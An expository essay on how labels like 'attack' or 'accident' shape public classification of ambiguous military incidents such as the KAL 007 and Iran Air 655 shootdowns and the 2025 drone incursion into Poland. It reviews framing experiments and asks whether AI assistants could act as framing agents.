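# AI Assistants and How the Public Classifies Ambiguous Military Events

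## What it means to classify a military event, and where an assistant comes in

An ambiguous military event is an incident of possible military significance whose cause, responsible party or intent nobody has yet established. It could be an explosion near a pipeline, a drone crossing a border or a coast guard ship stopping a merchant vessel. Officials, journalists and the public usually have to label such an event before any investigation ends, and the label can affect how strongly people want their government to respond. People now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude about the news, so they may get the label from an assistant.

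Two events from the 1980s show how differently similar events can be named. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, during a clash with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died.

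In a 1991 study, the political scientist Robert Entman compared American coverage of the shootdowns of a Korean flight in 1983 and an Iranian flight in 1988. The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran*, an opinion article that draws on the study, quotes its main finding that the media "emphasized the moral bankruptcy and guilt of the perpetrating nation" after the Korean shootdown, but played down guilt and focused on the difficulty of operating complex military technology after the Iranian one. In the two weeks after each event, Time and Newsweek together gave the Korean flight 51 pages and the Iranian flight 20, and The New York Times ran 286 articles on the first and 102 on the second. Newsweek's 1983 cover read "Murder in the Air". In 1988 its headline was "Why it happened", while Time's cover story was about travel to Mars. The words The New York Times and The Washington Post used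 most often included "brutal", "deliberate" and "murderous" for the Korean case, and "mistaken", "tragic" and "understandable" for the Iranian one.

President Reagan's language changed in the same way. In his address of 5 September 1983 (Reagan Library, *KAL Massacre II* folder), he called the Korean shootdown a "massacre" and a "crime against humanity". In his statement of 3 July 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), he called the Iranian one "a proper defensive action" and "a terrible human tragedy".

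The comparison is suggestive, but the two events differed in ways that alone could have led an editor to treat them differently. Soviet forces had tracked the 747 for about two and a half hours in peacetime, and Moscow at first denied firing. The Vincennes was in a fight, and Reagan acknowledged the shootdown the same day. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the newspapers' words from the effect of the president's. Researchers have had to run experiments in which only the label changes to do that.

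### Frames, labels and what they leave out

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as choosing "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Reagan's 1983 address did all four. He presented the killing of innocent people as the problem, blamed a Soviet system with no regard for human life, and called the act "barbarism". His remedies ranged from suspending talks with Moscow to maintaining military strength. In 1988 he said an aircraft had flown towards a warship and ignored its warnings, expressed regret and promised an investigation.

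A frame presents an event in a way that stresses some causes, judgements and remedies over others. Classification means deciding what kind of event it is, such as an accident, sabotage, law enforcement, a blockade or an attack. A label is the word or phrase that states the classification, such as "quarantine" or "act of war", and is the shortest form a frame can take. Attribution means determining who caused the event and whether they meant to.

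An early label can be hard to replace, even with a better one. Entman observes that once people widely accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Outlook India's *Saying Everything, Except Who Did It* makes this complaint about coverage of the 2026 war on Iran. The New York Times headline about an American strike on an elementary school, "Iran Says Dozens Are Killed In Strike on School", did not name the attacker, while its headline about a strike that killed nine people in an Israeli city identified the weapon as Iranian. The complaint has some merit, but an editor may also leave out the attacker because nobody has yet established who it was. Readers cannot tell from the headline alone whether the omission reflects caution or bias.

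### Four questions inside one report

An early report of a military incident tends to mix claims about what happened, who did it, whether they meant it, and what it counts as. Secretary of State George Shultz's briefing on the morning of 1 September 1983, which is in the same Reagan Library folder, is an example. Shultz gave a timeline to the minute and attributed the missile to a Soviet pilot. He refused to speculate about how senior the people behind the decision were, and said he had no explanation to offer. Although the question of intent was still open, he had already made a moral judgement, saying that the United States could see "no excuse whatsoever for this appalling act".

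| Question | Korean Air Lines 007 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Air-to-air missiles hit a Boeing 747, which crashed near Sakhalin | A warship's fire destroyed an Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz |
| Who did it? | A Soviet fighter pilot, on orders from the ground | The crew of USS Vincennes |
| Did they mean it? | They meant to destroy the aircraft, but probably did not know it was an airliner | Washington: the crew took it for an attacking fighter. Tehran: they acted deliberately |
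| What does it count as? | Washington: a massacre. Moscow: a justified response to a spy flight | Washington: an accident and a justifiable defence. Tehran: an act of aggression |

Intent is hard to pin down because a person can mean to fire without meaning to kill civilians. Gennadiy Osipovich, the Soviet pilot, certainly meant to destroy his target. Reagan told the nation that no pilot could have mistaken a 747 for anything but a civilian airliner. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013), American intelligence already had reason to doubt this. By the afternoon of 1 September, translations of intercepted Soviet radio traffic indicated that Soviet officers might have believed they were following an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane that had been flying in the area. Intelligence agencies later agreed that the Soviets probably did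 not know what they were shooting at. Benjamin Fischer, an intelligence analyst who wrote a history of the period for the CIA, concluded that the right charge would have been something like criminally negligent manslaughter instead of premeditated murder. He noted that the official American position never changed from the initial assessment.

Fischer's remark also suggests why the classification of an event can remain unsettled after people have answered every other question about it. "Manslaughter" and "murder" can both describe the same pilot firing the same missile and killing the same people. Choosing between them requires a standard as well as the facts, and more evidence about the event will not settle which standard to use. One person may apply criminal law, another a treaty on aviation, and a third a moral view about how much care a crew owes civilians before it fires.

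In the Iranian case, a White House statement of 11 July 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) described the actions of the Vincennes as "justifiable defensive actions" and, in the next sentence, described the event as an "accident". The two descriptions can be consistent if the crew fired on purpose and hit the wrong target, but they point towards different remedies. A state that calls its act a justified defence concedes no fault, so the White House offered the families compensation *ex gratia*, as a favour and without admitting any legal duty.

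Iran took the shootdown to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* records Iran's argument that the United States had violated two aviation treaties, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and the Montreal Convention of 1971, and the United States' objection that the court had no jurisdiction. The two governments began to negotiate before the judges could hear that objection, and they withdrew the case in February 1996, so the court never ruled on how to classify the shootdown. In the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle this and certain other cases, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The agreement repeats the phrase "terrible human tragedy" and provides that it sets no legal precedent.

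### What an assistant is

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, or an AI feature in a search engine or social network, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next.

An assistant can answer from training or from retrieval, and the difference matters a great deal for breaking news. An answer from training rests on patterns the model learned before its release. That may be enough for a question about 1983, but the model has no record of a ship that sank this morning, so it can draw only on what it learned about other sinkings and what the user included in the question. An assistant that answers from retrieval first searches for current pages and bases its answer on them. The answer can then be up to date, but it also depends on what those pages contain, including any label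 their writers have already used. With either method, a label can enter at several steps between the question and the answer.

*The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, provides some evidence that models differ in their classifications. Ülgen gave ten prompts on international affairs to five models: ChatGPT, Meta's Llama, the French model Mistral and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. One prompt stated that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law. Mistral's answer agreed. ChatGPT's answer described the intervention as having moral justifications but not being fully compatible with the law. Llama's answer condemned it outright, and Doubao's called it a "hegemonic war action". On whether Hamas is a terrorist entity, the answers from ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral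 were yes, Doubao's was no, and Qwen's was that the group's status should not be reduced to a simple label.

Ülgen found no invented facts in any of the answers. The models differed in how they classified agreed facts, the same kind of question the airliner cases left open. Answers also varied by language, with Qwen rating Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement as not entirely valid when asked in English but as reasonable when asked in Chinese. The test was small, it used models that are now old, and each prompt pressed for a firm position, which an ordinary user might not do. It also covered long-running disputes, which have plentiful training text, unlike an event two hours old.

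### When an assistant would count as a framing agent

An assistant is a framing agent if it shapes how the public classifies an event and does more than pass a classification along. A label in an answer does not influence anyone by itself, so three conditions must all hold for an assistant to be one.

The assistant has to choose among labels already in circulation, either by stating one outright or by using it in passing. Passing use is easy to miss. In July 1988 The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television news programme, reported both sides' accounts of the downing of the Iranian airliner. American officials said their personnel had mistaken the plane for a fighter, while Iranian officials called the shootdown a deliberate act of aggression. In the same bulletin the programme called the event "the Persian Gulf tragedy", which was close to the president's own wording. An assistant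 can choose a label in this sense without holding an opinion. Entman locates frames in the text as well as in the communicator's mind, so researchers can look for a frame in an answer without deciding whether any belief lies behind it.

The assistant's answer also has to reach people before they have decided how to classify the event. Someone who has watched a presidential address and discussed it at work may already have a firm classification in mind when they read the answer.

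It also has to change what they would otherwise have concluded. This is the most demanding condition, because the comparison is with what the same person would have concluded from television, a search page or a social feed. Entman warns that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. If the assistant uses the word "attack" on a day when every front page uses it too, it may have almost no effect on how people classify the event.

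A serious rival hypothesis has two versions. In the first, assistants only repeat labels that come from officials and news outlets and reach the answer through retrieval. Entman's later work supports this account of where labels start. In the "cascading activation" model of his *Projections of Power* (2003), news frames flow down from the White House to other Washington elites, then to the media and then to the public. The airliner coverage fits the model well, since the press and the president used much the same vocabulary in both years. On this view, an assistant belongs at the bottom of the cascade, and anyone who worries about hasty labels should look at the officials at the top.

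In the other version, assistants slow a rush to judgement. A person who asks whether a blast was an act of war may get a reply that nobody knows yet, along with the competing accounts, where a partisan feed would have given a verdict. Ülgen offers a little support for this too, reporting that ChatGPT listed arguments for and against each prompt despite instructions to take a firm stance. However, it then added its own conclusion, usually a liberal one.

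The two hypotheses can each be right about different crises, or about different assistants in the same crisis, so choosing between them takes evidence on several questions. The first is whether a label changes support for force when the facts stay the same. If it does, the next questions are how fast people settle on an interpretation and whether a correction can undo it. It also matters how an assistant composes an answer about a breaking event, and what assistants have told people during real crises. The size of any effect depends on how many people ask and how much the answers change their views. A Chinese "quarantine" of Taiwan and a damaged cable in the Baltic are cases where these questions can be considered together and the proposed remedies tested. The main remedies are stating uncertainty and citing sources, followed by rules that companies, auditors and lawmakers might impose.

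## How labels and frames change support for using force

A label can change a country's response to an event only if people accept the label and then want something different done because of it. Political scientists have mostly studied these two steps separately. Some experiments measure what makes people call an event terrorism. Fewer test whether reading a label or frame increases support for force. Results from one kind of experiment can't substitute for results from the other, because a person may agree that a bombing was terrorism and still want the police to handle it.

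Nearly all of this work uses vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of a story and then ask for their views. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in the answers to the difference in the text.

### What makes people apply a severe label

Most of the research concerns the word "terrorism". Like "act of war", it describes an event and implies that the event calls for a strong response. Huff and Kertzer (2018), in *How the Public Defines Terrorism*, showed 1,400 American adults short summaries of violent incidents and asked whether each one was terrorism. They used a conjoint experiment, in which a computer builds each summary by randomly picking one option for every feature, such as the tactic, the casualties, the target, the perpetrator's identity and the motive.

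Picking features at random lets a researcher measure the effect of one feature while the others vary. Suppose the stories describe an explosion at a port and differ only in whether officials have blamed a foreign state and whether anybody died. The invented figures below show the share of readers who call the explosion an attack.

| | State named | Author unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People died | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
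| Nobody died | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Naming a state raises the share by 10 percentage points on average, a figure researchers call the average marginal component effect. The effect depends on the mix of stories. If people had died in three quarters of them, the averages would have been 65% and 54%, and the effect 11 points. It also depends on which options the researcher chose to compare, so a larger effect for one feature doesn't prove that the feature matters more in general.

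Huff and Kertzer found that the tactic affected whether people called an incident terrorism more than the death toll did. People were more likely to apply the label to a bombing that hurt nobody than to a shooting or hostage-taking that killed two. They were most likely to apply it to violence meant to change a policy or overthrow a government, and least likely to apply it to violence over a personal dispute. Whether the target was civilian or military made little difference, although that distinction is central to many legal definitions.

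Huff and Kertzer then used the results to predict how Americans would classify real events under different descriptions. For an incident like the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, they predicted a 48% chance that people would see terrorism if the gunman had no clear motive, and 35% if the account mentioned a history of mental illness. The chance rose to 66% if he had policy goals, and to 73% if he was also Muslim. *How Do We Know Terrorism When We See It?* gives a range of about 30% to 82% for the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, depending on choices such as whether to count a Facebook post pledging allegiance to Islamic State as a foreign tie.

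These are a model's predictions. Nobody in the survey read competing accounts of Las Vegas, and the widest gaps come from changing several features at once. But investigators often need days or weeks to confirm the features that changed the predictions most, so an early account that guesses at a motive may determine which label people use before anyone knows whether the guess is right.

Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, ran a larger conjoint in the United States, Britain and Israel. In August 2020 they asked 3,036 people to say whether each of seven invented incidents was cyberterrorism, which produced 21,238 ratings. Each incident combined an attacker, a method, a motive, an outcome and a target. Some of the effects were:

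| Feature of the incident | Compared with | Change in the chance of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown attacker | A foreign country | −8.7 points |
| Individual hacker | A foreign country | −7.3 points |
| Unknown motive | Revenge | −3.1 points |
| Aim of overthrowing the government | Revenge | +6.7 points |
| Major explosion | No casualties or damage | +5.4 points |
| Private data stolen and published | No casualties or damage | +9.0 points |
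| Described as "an attack" | Described as "a cyberattack" | −12.7 points |

The largest effect in the table comes from a change of wording, but it is weak evidence about the emotional force of words. Readers learn from the word "cyberattack" that the attacker used a computer, and without that fact many had no reason to choose a label beginning with "cyber". The figures for unknown attackers and motives are more useful here. People were less likely to choose the severe label when the story omitted those details, and the pattern was similar in all three countries.

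In many military incidents, readers can't tell whether anyone acted on purpose. *Wait, I'm being terrorized?* (Leung, 2023), a master's project at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested this kind of ambiguity. Canadian volunteers read a news story about six deaths at a Vancouver shipping terminal, caused by either a fire or a bomb. In half of the stories, a radical environmental group, the Earth Liberation Front, claimed responsibility. Participants then rated their agreement that the event was terrorism on a scale from 1 to 7. The fire scored about 3 without a claim of responsibility and about 6 with one, while the bomb scored about 5 without a claim and about 6.5 with one.

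The claim of responsibility therefore moved opinion by three points where the cause was unclear and by half that where the tactic already suggested intent. Leung analysed only 173 responses, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a fire has many innocent explanations and the claim removes most of them. Readers who changed their minds because of the claim were reasoning well, since it is strong evidence, much stronger than a bare label.

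In all three experiments, people based their choice of label largely on who did it and why. A news source can therefore push readers towards "terrorism" or "act of war" without using either term, by naming a suspect or assuming a motive. The restraint people show towards unknown attackers may also weaken once someone names a suspect, even on weak evidence. According to *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, people who are unsure who was behind a cyberattack rely on their existing views of the suspected country, and are less likely to give the benefit of the doubt to a rival than to an ally.

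### Whether the label changes what people want done

Only one of the experiments described here comes close to changing a label and nothing else. *Is terrorism necessarily violent?* (Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter, 2023) reports a May 2022 survey of 2,005 Israeli Jews. Each participant read one sentence in which unnamed Israeli leaders condemned a Palestinian action: an attempt to kill Israelis, a campaign for an economic boycott, a petition to the international court in The Hague, or illegal building in the West Bank. Half read a plain description of the action, and the other half read the same description with a label attached, such as "economic terror" for the boycott. Everyone then answered, on scales from 1 to 10, whether the action was an act of terror, whether it was legitimate, and whether Israel would be justified in using force to stop it, including through its army and intelligence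 services.

Across the three nonviolent actions, the label raised average agreement that the action was terror from 6.4 to 6.8. Support for force also rose, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. If the label had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time (p = 0.088), and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Participants' agreement that the Palestinians' action was terror was about 1.8 points higher for violence than for nonviolent action, more than four times the effect of the leaders' label.

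The label's effect differed greatly between political groups. Among voters for centrist parties, it raised average support for force from 6.3 to 7.2, and the estimated share who strongly supported force (a score of 8 or more) rose from 38.4% to 53.2%. Right-wing voters already rated nonviolent acts nearly as harshly as violence, so the label could add little. Left-wing voters' support could have risen more, but it mostly stayed the same.

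Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter had not predicted this. Before the survey they had registered two rival predictions, that the label would work best on the right or on the left. An unexpected result in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than a predicted one. But they found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,135 Americans, using actions by Iran, and the label had the largest effect on independents. That makes a fluke less likely, although the Americans were volunteers who were older, richer and more often male than the population.

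The Israeli survey concerned a long conflict in which most people already had an opinion. Cyberattacks are closer to the ambiguous events at issue here, because the public has few precedents for deciding how to respond. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, asked 2,000 Americans, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, about an invented Russian cyberattack. They varied four things, with two options each:

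- whether the attack drained bank accounts or caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed people
- whether the harm reached hundreds of Americans or thousands
- whether intelligence officials said Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved
- whether that assessment had the support of both political parties

Deaths raised support for retaliatory airstrikes by about 32%. Agreement between the parties raised support for airstrikes, sanctions and a retaliatory cyberattack by about 6% each. The number of victims had an effect of almost 4% on support for airstrikes, which just missed statistical significance.

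The degree of certainty made no appreciable difference. Kreps and Das suggest that people may not distinguish between "probably" and "almost certainly", or that the news about party support may have outweighed the difference. A reader who sees "probably" may therefore be about as ready to support retaliation as one who sees "almost certainly". The experiment had no version in which officials said they didn't know who was responsible, so it doesn't show that people ignore uncertainty altogether.

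None of this isolates the effect of a label, because a nuclear meltdown and a bank theft are different events. Some evidence suggests that the category matters even when the harm is the same. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) cites a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which people were less willing to retaliate for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. The 2023 paper's own results differ from those of Kreps and Das. It reports high support for retaliation whatever the scale of an attack, and finds that the factor contributing most to that support was whether the attack was covert.

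Leaders usually put a label in a longer account of who the enemy is and what is at stake. Feinstein (2016), in *Pulling the Trigger*, tested such an account in a June 2011 survey of a representative sample of 558 Americans about Iran's nuclear programme. One group heard a recording that Feinstein presented as a leaked statement by President Obama. In it, the speaker threatened air strikes, described Iran's rulers as extremists who hated America and said that the United States could not "be blackmailed". Another group heard a version in which the United Nations Security Council issued the ultimatum and the United States would join a coalition. A control group learned only that the president was about to issue an ultimatum and that air strikes might follow.

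The nationalist statement raised support for the strikes by 0.21 on a measure built from six-point questions, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The United Nations version had no detectable effect. Feinstein traced the nationalist statement's effect to what he calls national hubris, the belief that one's country is superior and should get its way. The statement raised hubris by about 10%, and its remaining effect on support was close to zero once he accounted for hubris. The statement did not make people significantly angrier, more afraid or more confident of success.

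That result suggests a frame might increase support for force through a sense of national standing, without changing people's estimate of the danger. But it isn't a clean test of framing, because the nationalist statement also asserted that Iran sponsored al-Qaeda and that groups it backed were planning attacks on American targets. The other version left out those claims, and some listeners may have supported the strikes because of them.

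In two experiments on the 1999 Kosovo crisis, the political scientists Adam Berinsky and Donald Kinder slightly altered real news reports to present the war either as a humanitarian story or as a story about the risks to America. The framing influenced how participants remembered and organised the facts, and through that their opinion of the intervention. A recent experiment suggests that such effects depend on the audience. In *Marketing Military Intervention*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Hampson (2026) compared humanitarian, national-security and global-leadership arguments for intervention. All three raised support, but only the national-security argument had a statistically significant effect. It raised support among Republicans, while none of the three had a significant effect on Democrats.

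### Evidence that facts outweigh wording

Other experiments found that wording made almost no difference. Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, surveyed 2,072 Americans and, in two waves, 2,628 and 2,140 British adults about possible air strikes. One experiment involved strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, with expected civilian deaths as high as 50,000. Some participants read about "civilian casualties" and others about "ordinary Iranians". Two further versions, used only in Britain, stressed the victims' innocence, and one of these mentioned women and children.

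In both countries, support fell as the number of deaths rose, and the choice of words had no significant effect on average support. In the British data, support may have fallen faster at high death tolls when the victims were described as "ordinary" people, but the evidence was weak and the pattern didn't appear in the American data. In another experiment, Johns and Davies went further by giving British participants a newspaper report about one victim, in most versions with a photograph. They conclude that numbers mattered more than even strongly humanising frames. In a separate experiment about an invented country, the effect of casualties didn't depend on whether the country was Muslim or Christian.

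This counts strongly against the idea that a few words can swing the public towards or away from war, because the samples were large and most people would expect the frames to work. However, the frames changed how the victims of a planned strike were described, not what kind of event it was. Participants knew who would attack, what they would hit and how many people would die. After an unexplained explosion, readers know none of this, so a label may plausibly influence them more, though these experiments don't test that.

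Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, also found that Americans respond strongly to the substance of a proposed intervention. In a conjoint experiment, they showed 3,360 people ten plans for a mission to protect an invented minority, the Braam, from ethnic cleansing. Participants saw the plans in pairs and chose one from each pair. The plans varied in how many of the Braam wanted the intervention, how many civilians it would kill and how likely it was to succeed.

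| Feature of the plan | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the Braam consent | Almost none do | +19 points |
| 95% chance of success | 50% chance | +19 points |
| About 2,000 deaths among the Braam | None | −24 points |
| About 2,000 deaths among the majority | None | −22 points |

Consent mattered even in plans that would kill no civilians. Dill and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans object on principle to rescuing people who don't want it. They also warn against ranking the features by the size of their effects, because the effect of deaths would probably have been smaller if the highest death toll on their list had been 20 instead of 2,000.

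These effects are much bigger than the label's effect on the whole Israeli sample, although the scales differ, so the comparison is inexact. They suggest that a public with relevant facts will use them. Framing may still be harmful, because leaders often frame an intervention by making claims about such facts. Dill and colleagues point out that Vice President Dick Cheney predicted in 2003 that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. A listener who believed him would have thought that the local population consented. The word "liberation" can imply the same thing.

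An experiment can also fail to detect a frame's effect because participants had already absorbed the frame. Peter Beattie of the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested whether media frames and people's values affected how they chose to resolve a conflict. Neither had a measurable effect. Participants overwhelmingly chose humanitarian intervention, even when it went against their own political values. Beattie concludes that the mainstream media's humanitarian frame had already shaped their opinions. Participants might equally have favoured intervention on its merits, and the lack of an effect is consistent with either explanation.

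### What happens when people meet competing frames

In most of these experiments, participants read one account that nobody contradicted, which rarely happens in a real crisis. As the first section described, American and Iranian officials gave opposite accounts of the 1988 airliner shootdown in the same news bulletin. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments*, observe that researchers had mostly studied frames without competing ones. Their example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether politicians present it as a matter of free speech or of public safety, though citizens following a real dispute would usually hear both.

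In experiments on urban growth and an extremist rally, Chong and Druckman found that competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. So two rival labels won't necessarily cancel each other out, since readers may find one much more convincing. Adding a second interpretation to a news report might do little if that interpretation is weak.

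Corstange and York gave a representative sample of Syrian refugees in Lebanon different explanations of why Syrians were fighting. Supporters of the Syrian government placed much more importance on fighting when they heard only that the war was a sectarian conflict, but this effect disappeared when they also heard rival explanations. Because the refugees had direct experience of the war, their opinions were probably harder to change than those of a distant public reading about an incident for the first time.

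In a review of framing in general, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly describe its effects as powerful but not inevitable, because people can reframe an issue for themselves or others. In the first hours after a military incident, though, only one side may have spoken. People then encounter that side's label in conditions much closer to those of the one-sided experiments. How long the label's influence lasts after other accounts appear is a separate question.

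### Information equivalence and what readers infer from a label

A framing effect, strictly defined, is a change in opinion caused by how someone presents an event while the facts stay the same. Keeping the facts the same is hard because readers also infer facts from the wording. If a researcher gives two groups identical facts and changes only one word, the groups may still form different beliefs about what happened. Someone who reads about an "attack" on a pipeline will tend to assume that an attacker acted on purpose, and perhaps that the damage was serious.

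In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a story "information equivalent" if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the feature the researcher means to vary. Many experiments don't meet this condition, and nobody notices. For example, when a story describes a country as "a democracy", readers also change their guess about where it is. If they then become less willing to bomb it, the researcher can't tell whether they are responding to its political system or to where they think it is.

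An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the people in a survey read about "damage" to a pipeline and half about an "attack" on it. Support for retaliation is 40% in the first group and 52% in the second, so the label appears to be worth 12 points. Suppose also that 40% of the "damage" group believe a foreign state did it deliberately, compared with 60% of the "attack" group. In both groups, a given belief goes with the same level of support: 70% of those who blame a state would want to retaliate and 20% of everybody else, if the label affected them only through that belief. Expected support is then:

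- "damage": 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%
- "attack": 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

What readers inferred about the event accounts for 10 of the 12 points, and the word itself accounts for the other two. The calculation assumes that beliefs drive support, but some people may first decide they want retaliation and then adjust their beliefs to match.

The ten points may reflect a sensible inference by readers, who take "attack" as a sign that the official or reporter using the word has evidence they haven't seen. Often the writer does, but the inference is wrong when the writer has none. An AI assistant that repeats "attack" from an early headline can create this problem, because a reader may take its answer as a second, independent judgement when the headline and the answer both rest on the same thin report.

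Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the background facts in every version of the story. According to a summary of the work by Dafoe and colleagues, this helps with the details that the story specifies and with closely related beliefs, but readers can still make other inferences. Researchers can also include a random event in the story that explains why the feature varies. This can help with all of the background beliefs, but it introduces other complications.

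The Israeli experiment does fairly well by this standard. Both versions described a boycott campaign, which is a known activity, and the word "terror" gave readers little reason to imagine a different one. Feinstein's experiment does worse because the two presidential statements openly made different factual claims. Leung's experiment tested the effect of a claim of responsibility, so the large effect it found mostly measures how people respond to new evidence.

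When a military event is ambiguous, however, people want to know what happened and treat the label as part of the answer. A researcher who removed every inference they draw from the label would also remove much of its influence. It is useful to know both the effect of the word alone and its total effect, including the beliefs it creates. The total effect could be considerably larger than the word's own effect when hardly any facts are available.

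### How large the effect of a label alone might be

A defensible estimate of how much a label alone raises support for force among the whole public is zero to about half a point on a ten-point scale. The Israeli results fit this range. The label raised agreement that an act was terror by 0.4 points, and its effect on support for force was less certain. The range includes zero because Johns and Davies found no wording effects in their surveys. Feinstein's statement had a roughly similar effect relative to the length of its scale, even though it was a whole speech with added factual claims.

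For people without a firm view, the effect could reach about one point. Among Israeli centrists, a change of 0.9 points went with an increase of almost 15 percentage points in strong support for force. An effect this large could matter politically where the public is evenly divided and the government is watching the polls. The one-point figure comes mainly from one subgroup in one survey, so it is better treated as an upper estimate than as a typical result.

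Effects outside a survey may well be smaller. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The experiments changed people's knowledge and attitudes, whereas the announcements had a discernible effect only on people who had come across the relevant information, not on the public as a whole. Everyone in a survey experiment reads the text, but in ordinary life many people miss the news or pay little attention to it. On the other hand, survey participants usually see a label once, while people might see it dozens of times a day during a crisis.

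Very few studies isolate the effect of a label on support for force. Of the experiments described here, only Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter's Israeli survey and its American repeat changed the label, kept the described action the same and then measured support for force. They cite two earlier studies of labels, which had conflicting results. By their account, Baele and colleagues (2019) found that "terrorist" and "Islamist" labels increased support for harsher policies, whereas Feick and colleagues (2021) found that labels had a negligible effect on perceived threat compared with emotional descriptions of violence. All of these studies are about terrorism, and none tests whether people would support more force after reading "blockade" instead of "quarantine", or "attack" instead of "incident", when nobody yet knows what happened.

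## How quickly interpretations settle, and what corrections achieve

An assistant's influence on how people classify an event depends partly on how soon they settle on an interpretation. A common claim is that they settle within hours. The Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 allows a partial test of this claim, because researchers counted social media posts on the first day, pollsters surveyed the public twice within a week, and prosecutors announced findings a year later that can be compared with the early accounts.

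### The drones over Poland, 9–10 September 2025

The drones came from the east while Russia was attacking Ukraine. The first crossed the border at about 11.30 p.m. on 9 September and the last at about 6.30 the next morning, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). Poland counted 19 incursions, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Polish and NATO forces had shot down at least three drones.

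One rival explanation was circulating before the drones arrived. PISM's *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from a Polish foreign policy think tank, describes popular accounts on X claiming that Ukraine was planning a provocation on the Belarusian border to drag Poland into the war. Between 2 and 3 a.m., while drones were still arriving, a growing number of comments from fake accounts insisted that the incursion was the "Ukrainian provocation".

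Later on 10 September, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said that, in the assessment of the Polish and NATO air forces, the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted". EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* (2025) also quotes Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski, who said that every word questioning whether the action was deliberate supported Russian disinformation. Russia's defence ministry replied that its strike had no targets in Poland and that the drones it used had a range of less than 700 kilometres.

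Other explanations followed within hours. The Council for Resilience (2025), which advises the Polish foreign minister on disinformation, listed several from Russia and Belarus that contradicted one another. Some denied that Russia was responsible, while others blamed Ukraine, suggested that the drones had strayed off course, or questioned whether there was any evidence of an attack.

NATO was more cautious about intent than Sikorski. Nilsson-Julien (2025) reports in *Pro-Russian disinformation spreads false narrative about drone incursion in Poland* that the alliance said Russia had violated NATO airspace "whether or not Russia's actions were deliberate". By 12 September President Trump had said the incursion could have been a mistake, and both Tusk and Sikorski had rejected this. A Pole who followed the news for three days could therefore have heard that the event was a deliberate Russian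 act, a Ukrainian provocation or an accident.

### Counting posts and asking people

Res Futura, a Polish organisation that studies information security, published its count on 10 September, based on about 179,000 posts and comments on Facebook, X, YouTube and Instagram. The pollsters IBRiS and CBOS then interviewed people by telephone.

| | Res Futura | IBRiS | CBOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 10 September | 13–14 September | 15–16 September |
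| Sample | About 179,000 posts and comments | 1,067 people | 800 adults |
| What it measured | Whom the posts blamed | Whether the incursion of Russian drones could have been a mistake | Whether the violation was deliberate or accidental |
| Result | Ukraine 38%, Russia 34%, Polish government 15% | No 81.7%, yes 10.6%, undecided 7.7% | Deliberate 87%, accidental 6%, no answer 7% |

Res Futura counted comments rather than people, so its figures can differ widely from the polls. Someone who writes 50 comments counts 50 times in its figures and at most once in a poll. As an invented example, suppose 60% of Poles blamed Russia and 10% blamed Ukraine. If those who blamed Ukraine commented seven times as often as those who blamed Russia, slightly more comments would blame Ukraine than Russia, much as Res Futura found.

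Some of the posts may not have come from ordinary Poles. TVP Info, the news service of Poland's public broadcaster, quotes Res Futura's view that the repetition of the same narratives was typical of a coordinated operation and not only of citizens reacting spontaneously. Res Futura had good reason to look for such an operation, but repetition alone isn't enough to estimate what share of the comments came from one, since real people repeat slogans too.

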